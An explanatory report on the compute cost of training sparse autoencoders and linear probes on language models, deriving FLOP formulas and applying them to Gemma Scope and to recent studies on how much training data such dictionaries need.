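# What it costs to train sparse autoencoders and probes on large language models

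## What dictionaries and probes are, and what each has to pay for

Sparse autoencoders and probes are tools for finding out what a large language model represents internally while it processes text. Both belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it as well as from its answers. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of patterns in those numbers, called a dictionary, while a probe learns to recognise one pattern. Anthropic tried out sparse autoencoders when it assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 for misaligned behaviour in February 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

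Sparse autoencoders cost far more to train than probes. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Google DeepMind's open collection of dictionaries, says that sparse autoencoders can be very expensive and difficult to train, unlike probes, and that this has limited what researchers attempt with them. Each tool's costs depend on what it does with a model's internal numbers.

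### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and converts the result into a prediction of the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small ordinary neural network that works on each token's vector separately.

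Each part computes a result from the vector and adds it back in, rather than overwriting the vector. At any depth, then, a token's running vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Its length, written d here, ranges from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

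An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one place inside it, and a site is a place in a layer where one can read activations. Lieberum and colleagues read three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. With three sites per layer, a 40-layer model produces 120 activations for each token.

### Why a concept may be a direction

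A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading an activation one number at a time, as if the 512th number stood for French, mostly fails. Reading it along directions works better. In word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a unit in the next layer needs only one weighted sum to pick out anything that lies along a direction. Anything stored in a more complicated shape would take several steps to recover.

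Representing concepts as directions also lets a model store many more concepts than it has dimensions. A vector of d numbers allows only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other a little, but the interference stays small as long as few are present at once. This arrangement is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training small networks to fit five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

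*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. There are good counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, since finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes both search for directions, so they are likely to capture a circle badly or in pieces.

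### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network of two layers that takes in an activation and tries to give the same activation back. The first layer, the encoder, converts the activation x into a much longer vector f, and the second, the decoder, rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(A·x + a)

x̂ = B·f + c

Here A and B are tables of weights, a and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, and each latent's direction is its own column of B. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. The number of latents, n, is the width of the dictionary, and n/d is the expansion factor. Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues keep that word for the concepts that the language model is thought to use, which is sensible because a learned direction may not match any of them.

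Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could copy its input using a dense mixture of all its latents, from which nobody would learn anything. If the penalty were the only term, the autoencoder would minimize it by activating no latents. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error.

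Designs differ mainly in the second term. For the dictionaries that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of the latent's direction. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening the direction to match. Gemma Scope penalises the number of active latents instead of their strength. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the K strongest latents for each token. In every design, only a small fraction of the latents respond to any one token. Some, called dead latents, never respond over a long sample of text, often 10 million tokens, and the compute used to train them is wasted.

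### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations to detect one property. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a bias:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weight vector w is a direction, the sum w·x measures how far the activation extends along it, and σ squeezes the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. Each training example carries a label y, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is not. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the logistic loss small:

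−y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers, using probes that choose among many classes, and compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. A probe takes the model's activations as input and does not change the model.

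The basic linear probe in the work on Gemini averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, since a prompt usually needs one verdict. Other probes are more complex. An MLP probe passes activations through a small neural network before scoring them. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, which helps when only a small part of the text is relevant. A probe can also be built without a loss function. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes a direction by taking the average activation on text where a model is under test and subtracting the average on text where it is in ordinary use. It does this for six datasets at each of 80 layers, which gives 480 probes.

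The labels matter more than the formula, because a probe will use anything that separates the two groups of examples. If all the harmful prompts are long and all the harmless ones short, it may learn length. *Probing the Probes* (2025) documents classifiers that reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such accidental correlations. The usual defence is contrastive data, meaning labelled examples with and without the property that are matched as closely as possible in everything else. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a pair consists of the same question about the same claim, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), the same sentence continues with either "she" or "he". Matching reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Signatures of Steerability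 in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that, because of superposition, a direction found from limited data can also include whatever else tends to occur alongside the concept.

The dictionary needs no labels and is meant to list everything at a site, while the probe needs labels and tests for one thing chosen in advance. That choice can greatly affect the result. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model represented the board in terms of player and opponent, which the first probes weren't trained to detect.

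A dictionary doesn't require anyone to guess the right terms, but it isn't guaranteed to capture any particular concept. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted one kind of reconstruction error with a score of 0.925 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but no single latent in the dictionary passed the researchers' tests for the same property.

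### Two rules for counting arithmetic

Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In a model with N parameters (the weights it learned in training), processing one token, called a forward pass, takes about 2N FLOPs because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token. The extra 4N come from the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. *CWM* (2025) explains in its appendix that this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 16 billion FLOPs to process a token and 48 billion to train on one.

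Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which also gives the size of a standard transformer as N ≈ 12 × layers × d², excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors. The rules omit the compute needed to compare each token with the others in its context. As a fraction of 2N, that compute is the context length divided by 12d. For d = 4,096, it adds a negligible 2% at 1,024 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens it is twice as large as 2N. The 2N rule is therefore safe for ordinary passages but misleading for very long prompts.

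Collecting activations takes only forward passes, because the language model's weights stay fixed. Each pass can stop at the layer of interest. The 6N rule for estimating a language model's training compute also applies to training an autoencoder, with N as the number of weights in the autoencoder.

### What is on the dictionary's bill

The first step is harvesting, which means running the model over text to collect its activations, at up to 2N FLOPs per token. The text is cheap because it needs no labels, but training a dictionary takes a lot of it. The activations can be stored, or they can be discarded after use and the model run again for the next dictionary. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 32-bit precision fills 16 kilobytes, so storing a billion tokens' activations at one site takes about 16 terabytes. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk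 for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

Storing activations also lets dictionaries of different widths and designs share one harvest, as Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. To test how large the store has to be, they trained dictionaries on 1.28 billion activations from Llama-3.1 8B and varied how many were distinct, replaying the store to make up the rest. A dictionary of about 16,000 latents needed only 20 million distinct activations to come within half a percentage point of the best reconstruction, measured as the share of variance explained. One with 128,000 latents needed 160 million. These smaller stores cut storage by factors of 64 and 8. They also reduce the number of activations to harvest, but not the amount of training.

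Replay cannot supply a concept that is missing from the store. If tokens were independent, a concept found in one token out of 10 million would be missing from a store of 20 million tokens about 14% of the time, which may be too risky for a researcher looking for rare concepts. Reconstruction may also be too lenient a measure. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that training can work with substantially less data than large projects have used, but warns that good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible latents.

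The third item is training the autoencoder. Each dictionary usually covers one site. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that covering a whole model therefore means repeating this training across many layers, and often at several sites in each.

The last item is describing the latents, because training doesn't show what each one responds to. People can't do this by hand for millions of latents, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used a language model. They ran the dictionary over 10 million tokens, showed the model 40 short passages that activated a given latent, and asked for a description. A scoring model then had to use the description to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million latents, not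 including scoring. A description can still be wrong or too broad to be useful.

### What is on the probe's bill

To train a probe, a person or a model must first find or write examples that show the property, find similar examples that lack it, and label both. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled short attack prompts and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Expert time isn't measured in FLOPs, so the costs of dictionaries and probes are hard to express in a single unit.

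Training a probe also requires harvesting activations, at the same 2N FLOPs per token, but only over the labelled examples and often at a single layer. The last step is fitting the probe, which for a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. A linear probe on a residual stream of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters. Probes on other kinds of network can be large enough to be an obstacle. Alain and Bengio found that a single probe on the early layers of an image classifier could take up several gigabytes, because those layers output millions of numbers per image.

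## The compute needed to train one sparse autoencoder

Training a sparse autoencoder takes about 12nd FLOPs per token, where n is the number of latents and d is the length of the activation. Multiplying this by the number of tokens gives the training compute. Collecting the activations takes additional compute, usually more than the training itself for a single autoencoder of ordinary width.

### Six matrix operations

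Nearly all the arithmetic in a training step comes from six operations that each involve an entire weight matrix. In the table below, A is the encoder's weight matrix and B is the decoder's, as before, and e is the reconstruction error x̂ − x. A superscript T means that the matrix or vector is transposed, so its rows become columns.

| Operation | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | A·x | Scores every latent |
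| Decoder forward pass | B·f | Rebuilds the activation |
| Decoder gradient | e·fᵀ | Shows how to change the decoder's weights |
| Latent gradient | g = Bᵀ·e | Shows how each latent's strength should change |
| Encoder gradient | g·xᵀ | Shows how to change the encoder's weights |
| Input gradient | Aᵀ·g | Shows how to change an offset subtracted before encoding |

Each operation pairs each of the n latents with each of the d numbers in the activation. This takes nd multiplications and about nd additions, or 2nd FLOPs, so six such operations take 12nd FLOPs. The 6N rule gives the same answer because A and B have nd weights each, so N = 2nd.

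The input gradient is the only operation that some designs can skip. Lieberum and colleagues subtract the decoder's offset c from each activation before encoding it. Training adjusts c too, so backpropagation has to continue through the encoder to its input. An autoencoder that encodes x directly doesn't need this step and takes 10nd operations per token. The remaining work is small because the offsets and the sparsity penalty take only a few times n or d operations per token, and the optimizer updates the weights only once per batch of several thousand tokens.

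The formula also assumes that the encoder finds the active latents in a single pass. Some designs use several rounds, each of which takes more compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes one called BeFOND, which currently takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK, a common variant of TopK.

### A worked example on Gemma 2 9B

Gemma 2 9B is an open model from Google with about 9 billion parameters and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers. One of the standard widths in Gemma Scope is 131,072 latents, an expansion factor of about 37. An autoencoder of that size has 940 million weights, a tenth as many as the model it reads. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this width on 8 billion tokens:

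12 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token

5.6 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

The Gemma Scope paper gives enough detail to check this. One training step at this width took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's own AI processors, at a utilization of 50.8%. Utilization is the arithmetic the model required as a share of what the chips could have done at full speed. A step covers 4,096 tokens, so it takes 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs by the formula. Each chip peaks at 123 trillion operations a second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, so eight could do 4.4 × 10¹³ in 45 milliseconds. The calculated utilization is therefore 52%, very close to the reported figure. A count of 10nd would give 43%. The 2,304-number activations of the smaller Gemma 2 2B would give about a third, so the reported step almost certainly comes from the 9B model.

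Training on eight billion tokens takes 1.95 million such steps. At 45 milliseconds per step, the run takes about 24 hours on the eight chips, or 195 chip-hours.

Narrower dictionaries save less time than the formula suggests. An autoencoder has only two layers, so each step is short and the chips need a constant supply of new activations. In this example, 59 megabytes of activations must reach the chips every 45 milliseconds, or 1.3 gigabytes a second. Lieberum and colleagues found that as dictionaries get smaller, moving activations onto the chips eventually takes longer than the arithmetic. Cutting the latents to an eighth cuts the FLOPs to an eighth, but the chips may then be idle much of the time.

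### Harvesting costs more than training, once

Gemma 2 9B must first be run over the 8 billion tokens to collect the activations. At 2N FLOPs per token, this takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a little over three times the compute needed to train the dictionary. Stopping the model at layer 20 of 42 roughly halves that figure, but collecting the activations still takes more compute than training. *SPARC* (2025), which trains autoencoders on several models at once, likewise reports that when the activations were computed once and saved, training took little time compared with extracting them.

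The balance depends on the width. Harvesting costs the same per token for any dictionary, while training grows in proportion to n. On Gemma 2 9B the two are equal at about 430,000 latents, assuming a full pass through the model. Applying the formula to three of the widths in Gemma Scope, with the number of tokens used for each, gives these figures:

| Latents | Tokens | Training (FLOPs) | Harvesting, full pass (FLOPs) |
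|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |

For the narrowest dictionary, harvesting accounts for 96% of the total. For the widest it is less than a third.

These figures count the whole harvest toward one dictionary, but a single pass through the model computes the activations at every site. Gemma 2 9B has 126 sites, three in each of its 42 layers. If each site gets one dictionary, its share of the harvest is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, less than 3% of the compute needed to train a dictionary with 131,072 latents there. Training several dictionaries per site, with different widths and sparsity settings, makes the share per dictionary even smaller. Harvesting is therefore a small part of the total compute for a laboratory that trains hundreds of dictionaries, although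 it is the largest part for a researcher who trains only one.

Each autoencoder, however, needs its own training compute. The right sparsity isn't known in advance, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several autoencoders at each site with different sparsity penalties, using 12nd FLOPs per token for each. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a single autoencoder that learns to rebuild an activation from its strongest latent alone, from its strongest eight, from its strongest sixteen and so on, up to a chosen maximum. The resulting dictionary works at many levels of sparsity, and each training step takes almost exactly as long as an ordinary TopK step.

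### Skipping the zeros

The 12nd count treats f as a full vector, although nearly all of its entries are zero. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI avoided most of this wasted arithmetic when it trained dictionaries on GPT-4. They wrote kernels, low-level programs that run on the graphics chip, to multiply only the nonzero entries.

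In a TopK autoencoder, only K latents are active for each token. The decoder forward pass needs only K columns of B, because the other columns would be multiplied by zero, and the decoder gradient is zero outside those K columns. Inactive latents pass no gradient back to the encoder, so the latent and encoder gradients need to be computed only for the K active latents. Each of these four operations falls from 2nd FLOPs to 2Kd, which is a reduction of more than a thousandfold with 100 active latents out of 131,072.

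The input gradient adjusts an offset that is the same for every token, so only its total over the batch matters. To save compute, Gao and colleagues sum the latents' gradients across the batch, then multiply the sum by the encoder's weights once, instead of once per token.

The encoder forward pass still takes 2 × n × d operations, because the autoencoder must compute all n scores before it can find the K highest and skip the rest. Since this pass was one sixth of the original arithmetic, sparse kernels can reduce the total by at most a factor of six. The actual saving is smaller because graphics chips handle scattered entries less efficiently than large dense multiplications. Gao and colleagues confirm that the encoder pass made up much of the remaining compute and that its scores took up much of the memory. Their usual batch of 131,072 tokens, with a dictionary of the same width, requires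 holding 17 billion scores at once. They also added a second loss term to revive dead latents, which raised the compute by about 10%.

For the Gemma example, a perfect sixfold reduction would cut training compute from 4.5 × 10¹⁹ to 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If the harvest serves only that dictionary, the total falls by 19%. The kernels matter much more for very wide dictionaries, or for a suite that shares one harvest, because training then accounts for most of the compute. A reduction of more than sixfold would require an encoder that doesn't score every latent. Gao and colleagues suggest borrowing from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each input to one part of a large network, but they leave this for future work.

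### How many tokens are enough

The compute for both training and harvesting grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If 500 million tokens were enough, using them instead of 8 billion would reduce both by a factor of 16, far more than any kernel could.

Large projects have trained sparse autoencoders on billions of tokens. Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens for its narrowest dictionaries, 16 billion for its widest and 8 billion for the rest. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents until the reconstruction stopped improving. This took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate and the width, and wider dictionaries generally needed more. But the last part of training may improve the reconstruction very little, and few people had tested how much worse a dictionary would be after a much shorter run.

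*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, published in October 2026, compares autoencoders trained on different numbers of activations from Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Ghosh, Mathai and their co-authors trained four designs of autoencoder, with 16,384 or 65,536 latents, on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million activations. They used SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, to compare each one with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million.

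Reconstruction needed very little data. One test replaces the model's activations with the reconstructions and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives, on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is a model with those activations set to zero. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, those trained on 500 million tokens scored an average of 0.007 higher than those trained on 5 million, and 0.002 higher than those trained on 50 million. More data brought no steady benefit on other tests, including how well a single latent picks out a known concept and how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it will be active. On several tests, dictionaries trained on less data sometimes scored higher.

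Some of these tests are weak evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench and recommended dropping Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, two tests that measure what happens to a classifier when chosen latents are switched off. At some settings, scores on these tests fell as a dictionary was trained for longer, so a good score after 5 million tokens means little. Chanin also found that the standard single-latent concept test is too noisy to separate two dictionaries whose scores differ by less than about 0.035, and many of the differences between the small and large runs are smaller than that. The reconstruction result is more reliable, because reconstruction measures were the most stable in the audit.

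*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also tests whether a smaller run finds the same latents. It matches each latent in the small dictionary with one in the reference, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing decoder directions. A latent counts as recovered if both comparisons give the same match, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). The table shows the percentage of latents recovered.

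| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations almost equally well even if most of their directions differ. Dropping the similarity threshold makes the measured overlap much higher. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the two comparisons agreed on a partner for 67% of latents even at 5 million tokens. But such partners can have little in common. In one pair with middling similarity, the latent from the small run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

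The shortage of data may not explain all of this. Chanin cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of latents recur when the same autoencoder is trained twice on the same data from different random starting weights. By that standard, 29% at 50 million tokens looks about as good as a full rerun. But this comparison may make the small runs look better than they are. In two of the three example pairs in the October study, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). Among thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights, which would make them more alike than independent runs. The percentages rise steadily with data in every row, so more tokens clearly help, but how far they would rise beyond 500 million tokens is unknown.

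The study's largest budget is also an eighth of Gemma Scope's smallest, so the study doesn't test whether 8 billion tokens are better than 500 million, and it doesn't show that Gemma Scope wasted its compute. The extra tokens are likely to matter most for rare concepts. For example, a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 50 times in 500 million tokens and 800 times in 8 billion.

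The other reason is that even the small runs passed the full stream of text through the language model, then kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each portion. Their 5 million activations therefore came from a far wider range of documents than 5 million consecutive tokens would. Running the model on only 5 million tokens would save compute but give more repetitive data, and might give a worse dictionary. Choosing activations that were as far apart as possible, instead of choosing at random, gave latents that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but it made reconstruction worse.

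The number of training tokens needed therefore depends on what the dictionary is for. Tens of millions may be enough to compare designs by how well they reconstruct activations. A researcher who wants to treat a particular latent as a real part of the model has good reason to use far more, and to train a second dictionary to check whether it learns the same latent.

### What a small run costs in GPU-hours

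Most researchers train sparse autoencoders much smaller than the widest in Gemma Scope. Chanin trained several with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12, using one Nvidia H100 GPU. Each run took about 12 hours for 1.5 billion tokens, or about 3 hours for 300 million.

The formula gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for training in the longer run. Harvesting adds between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 8 × 10¹⁸, depending on whether the model stops at layer 12 or runs to the end. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the whole job would take between one and a quarter and two and a half hours. The real run took five to ten times as long, which is normal for research code that also has to load text, shuffle activations and save copies of the dictionary. The FLOP count is a good guide to relative costs, but a realistic hardware budget allows for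 several times the theoretical minimum.

Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations, which were generated from a known list of directions without a language model. Training each dictionary on 200 million samples took 20 to 30 minutes. Chanin attributes the speed to not using a language model, but these dictionaries were also only an eighth as wide, so the comparison isn't exact.

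Testing the dictionaries took much more compute than training them. Training the 16 dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B took about 84 H100-hours in total, and running the SAEBench tests on copies saved during training took another 500 to 650 H100-hours. Few projects would test so many copies, but even one pass through the tests can take a few hours per dictionary, about as long as the 300-million-token runs. Chanin estimates that the whole project, including exploratory runs left out of the paper, used two or three times the reported compute.

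## Gemma Scope: the cost of covering every layer

Gemma Scope is the best-documented case of what it costs to train dictionaries for a whole language model. Most earlier projects on modern models trained dictionaries at a single layer, which is enough to list the concepts a model represents there. Researchers need dictionaries at every layer to trace how the concepts in one layer produce those in the next. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained such a suite for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and publicly released the weights.

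### What Google DeepMind trained

The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, with over 30 million latents in total. The figure of 400 treats all the sparsity settings for one site and width as a single dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 dictionaries if each setting counts separately. The table shows what they trained and on how many tokens.

| Model | Latents | Where | Tokens |
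|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,384 | All 3 sites, all 26 layers | 4 billion |
| 2B | 65,536 | All 3 sites, all 26 layers | 8 billion |
| 2B | 32,768 to 524,288 (4 more widths) | Residual stream, layer 12 | 8 billion |
| 2B | 1,048,576 | Residual stream, 3 layers | 16 billion |
| 9B | 16,384 | All 3 sites, all 42 layers | 4 billion |
| 9B | 131,072 | All 3 sites, all 42 layers | 8 billion |
| 9B | 32,768 to 524,288 (4 more widths) | Residual stream, layer 20 | 8 billion |
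| 9B | 1,048,576 | Residual stream, 3 layers | 16 billion |
| 27B | 131,072 | Residual stream, 3 layers | 8 billion |
| 9B chat | 16,384 and 131,072 | Residual stream, 3 layers | 4 and 8 billion |

The rows that cover every layer supply nearly all the dictionaries. The 2B model has 78 sites and the 9B model has 126, which makes 408 dictionaries at two widths per site. The extra widths at layers 12 and 20 are for studying feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a wider one. The last row is for the version of Gemma 2 9B that Google trained further to follow instructions. The other rows are for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Lieberum and colleagues also trained one suite of transcoders on the 2B model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input.

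The vectors are not the same length at all three sites. At the attention site, Lieberum and colleagues join the outputs of all the attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention part) before the model converts them to the length of the residual stream. Gemma 2 9B has 16 heads that output 256 numbers each, so its attention activations have 4,096 numbers, compared with 3,584 in the residual stream. In the 2B model, the attention activations have 2,048 numbers, compared with 2,304 in the residual stream.

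### One total, two percentages

Google DeepMind has published the compute used for Gemma Scope only as percentages of the compute used to train two different models. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in their paper, and at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B in the July 2024 announcement.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives its training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². For Gemma 2 9B the total has to be worked out. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the models, gives 9.24 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. By the 6N rule:

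6 × 9.24 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs

Fifteen percent of that is 6.7 × 10²². The two figures therefore agree on a total of about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

The 15% compares the compute for dictionaries on three models with the training compute of one, Gemma 2 9B, so it doesn't measure the compute needed to add dictionaries to a single model. According to the announcement, it also leaves out part of the compute Google used for Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model by distillation, meaning it learned to match the probabilities a larger "teacher" model gave to each possible next token. Getting those probabilities required running the teacher, which was the 27B model according to Google's *Gemma explained*, over the training text. A forward pass through 27.2 billion parameters takes 54 billion FLOPs per token, and training the 9B model takes 55 billion, so producing the probabilities took almost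 as much compute as the training. Including that compute cuts the 15% roughly in half.

| Compared with | Training compute (FLOPs) | Gemma Scope's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B, without the teacher's labels | 4.4 × 10²³ | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with the teacher's labels | 8.8 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B together, without labels | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5% |

The last row makes the suite's compute look smaller than it was, because the 27B model accounts for most of the compute in that row and Gemma Scope covers only three of its layers. The 15% figure is a better estimate for covering every layer of one model, though it is a little high because it includes compute used for the other two models.

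### Where the compute went

Lieberum and colleagues do not break the total down, so the breakdown below is an estimate, made by applying the formula 12nd FLOPs per token to each row of the first table. The number of sparsity settings comes from the released files because the paper doesn't list it.

Google publishes the dictionaries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a separate folder for each setting. In *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, which holds the residual-stream dictionaries for the 9B model, layer 36 has six settings at 131,072 latents. The middle layer is an exception, with eight. For the 2B model, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* has six settings for the million-latent dictionary at layer 12 and five at 65,536 latents for layer 5. For the 27B model, *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res* has six settings.

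File sizes offer another check. The layer 9 folder in *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att*, Google's attention collection, takes up 28.5 gigabytes. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and activations of 4,096 numbers has 1.07 billion weights, which take up 4.3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A dictionary with 16,384 latents takes up an eighth of that. Six of the larger dictionaries and five of the smaller ones would total 28.5 gigabytes, which matches the folder's size.

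The estimate assumes that other layers have the same number of settings as these. It also assumes six settings for the million-latent dictionaries on the 9B model and for the extra widths at layers 12 and 20.

| Dictionaries | Sites | Settings | Training (FLOPs) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 131,072 latents | 126 | 6 | 3.6 × 10²² | 51% |
| 9B, 1,048,576 latents | 3 | 6 | 1.3 × 10²² | 19% |
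| 2B, 1,048,576 latents | 3 | 6 | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 12% |
| 2B, 65,536 latents | 78 | 5 | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 8% |
| 2B and 9B, extra widths | 2 | 6 | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 4% |
| 9B, 16,384 latents | 126 | 5 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3% |
| 27B, 131,072 latents | 3 | 6 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| 9B chat, both widths | 3 | 5 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1% |
| 2B, 16,384 latents | 78 | 5 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1% |
| Total | | | 7.0 × 10²² | 100% |

Harvesting activations adds about 1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, bringing the total to 7.1 × 10²². That is 23% of GPT-3's training compute and 16% of Gemma 2 9B's, consistent with the quoted "over 20%" and "about 15%".

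The estimate matches the published total a little too closely. Projects like this also involve failed runs and trial settings, so the total should be noticeably larger than the compute used for the released files. Google did make at least some extra runs, because according to the file history it removed some dictionaries it had trained at other learning rates. Perhaps the published percentages cover only the final runs, or perhaps each dictionary took a bit less arithmetic than 12nd. The published figures aren't precise enough to tell.

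Half of Gemma Scope's compute went to training dictionaries with 131,072 latents at every site of the 9B model. These 756 training runs would take about 150,000 chip-hours at the published speed of 45 milliseconds a step on eight TPUv3 chips.

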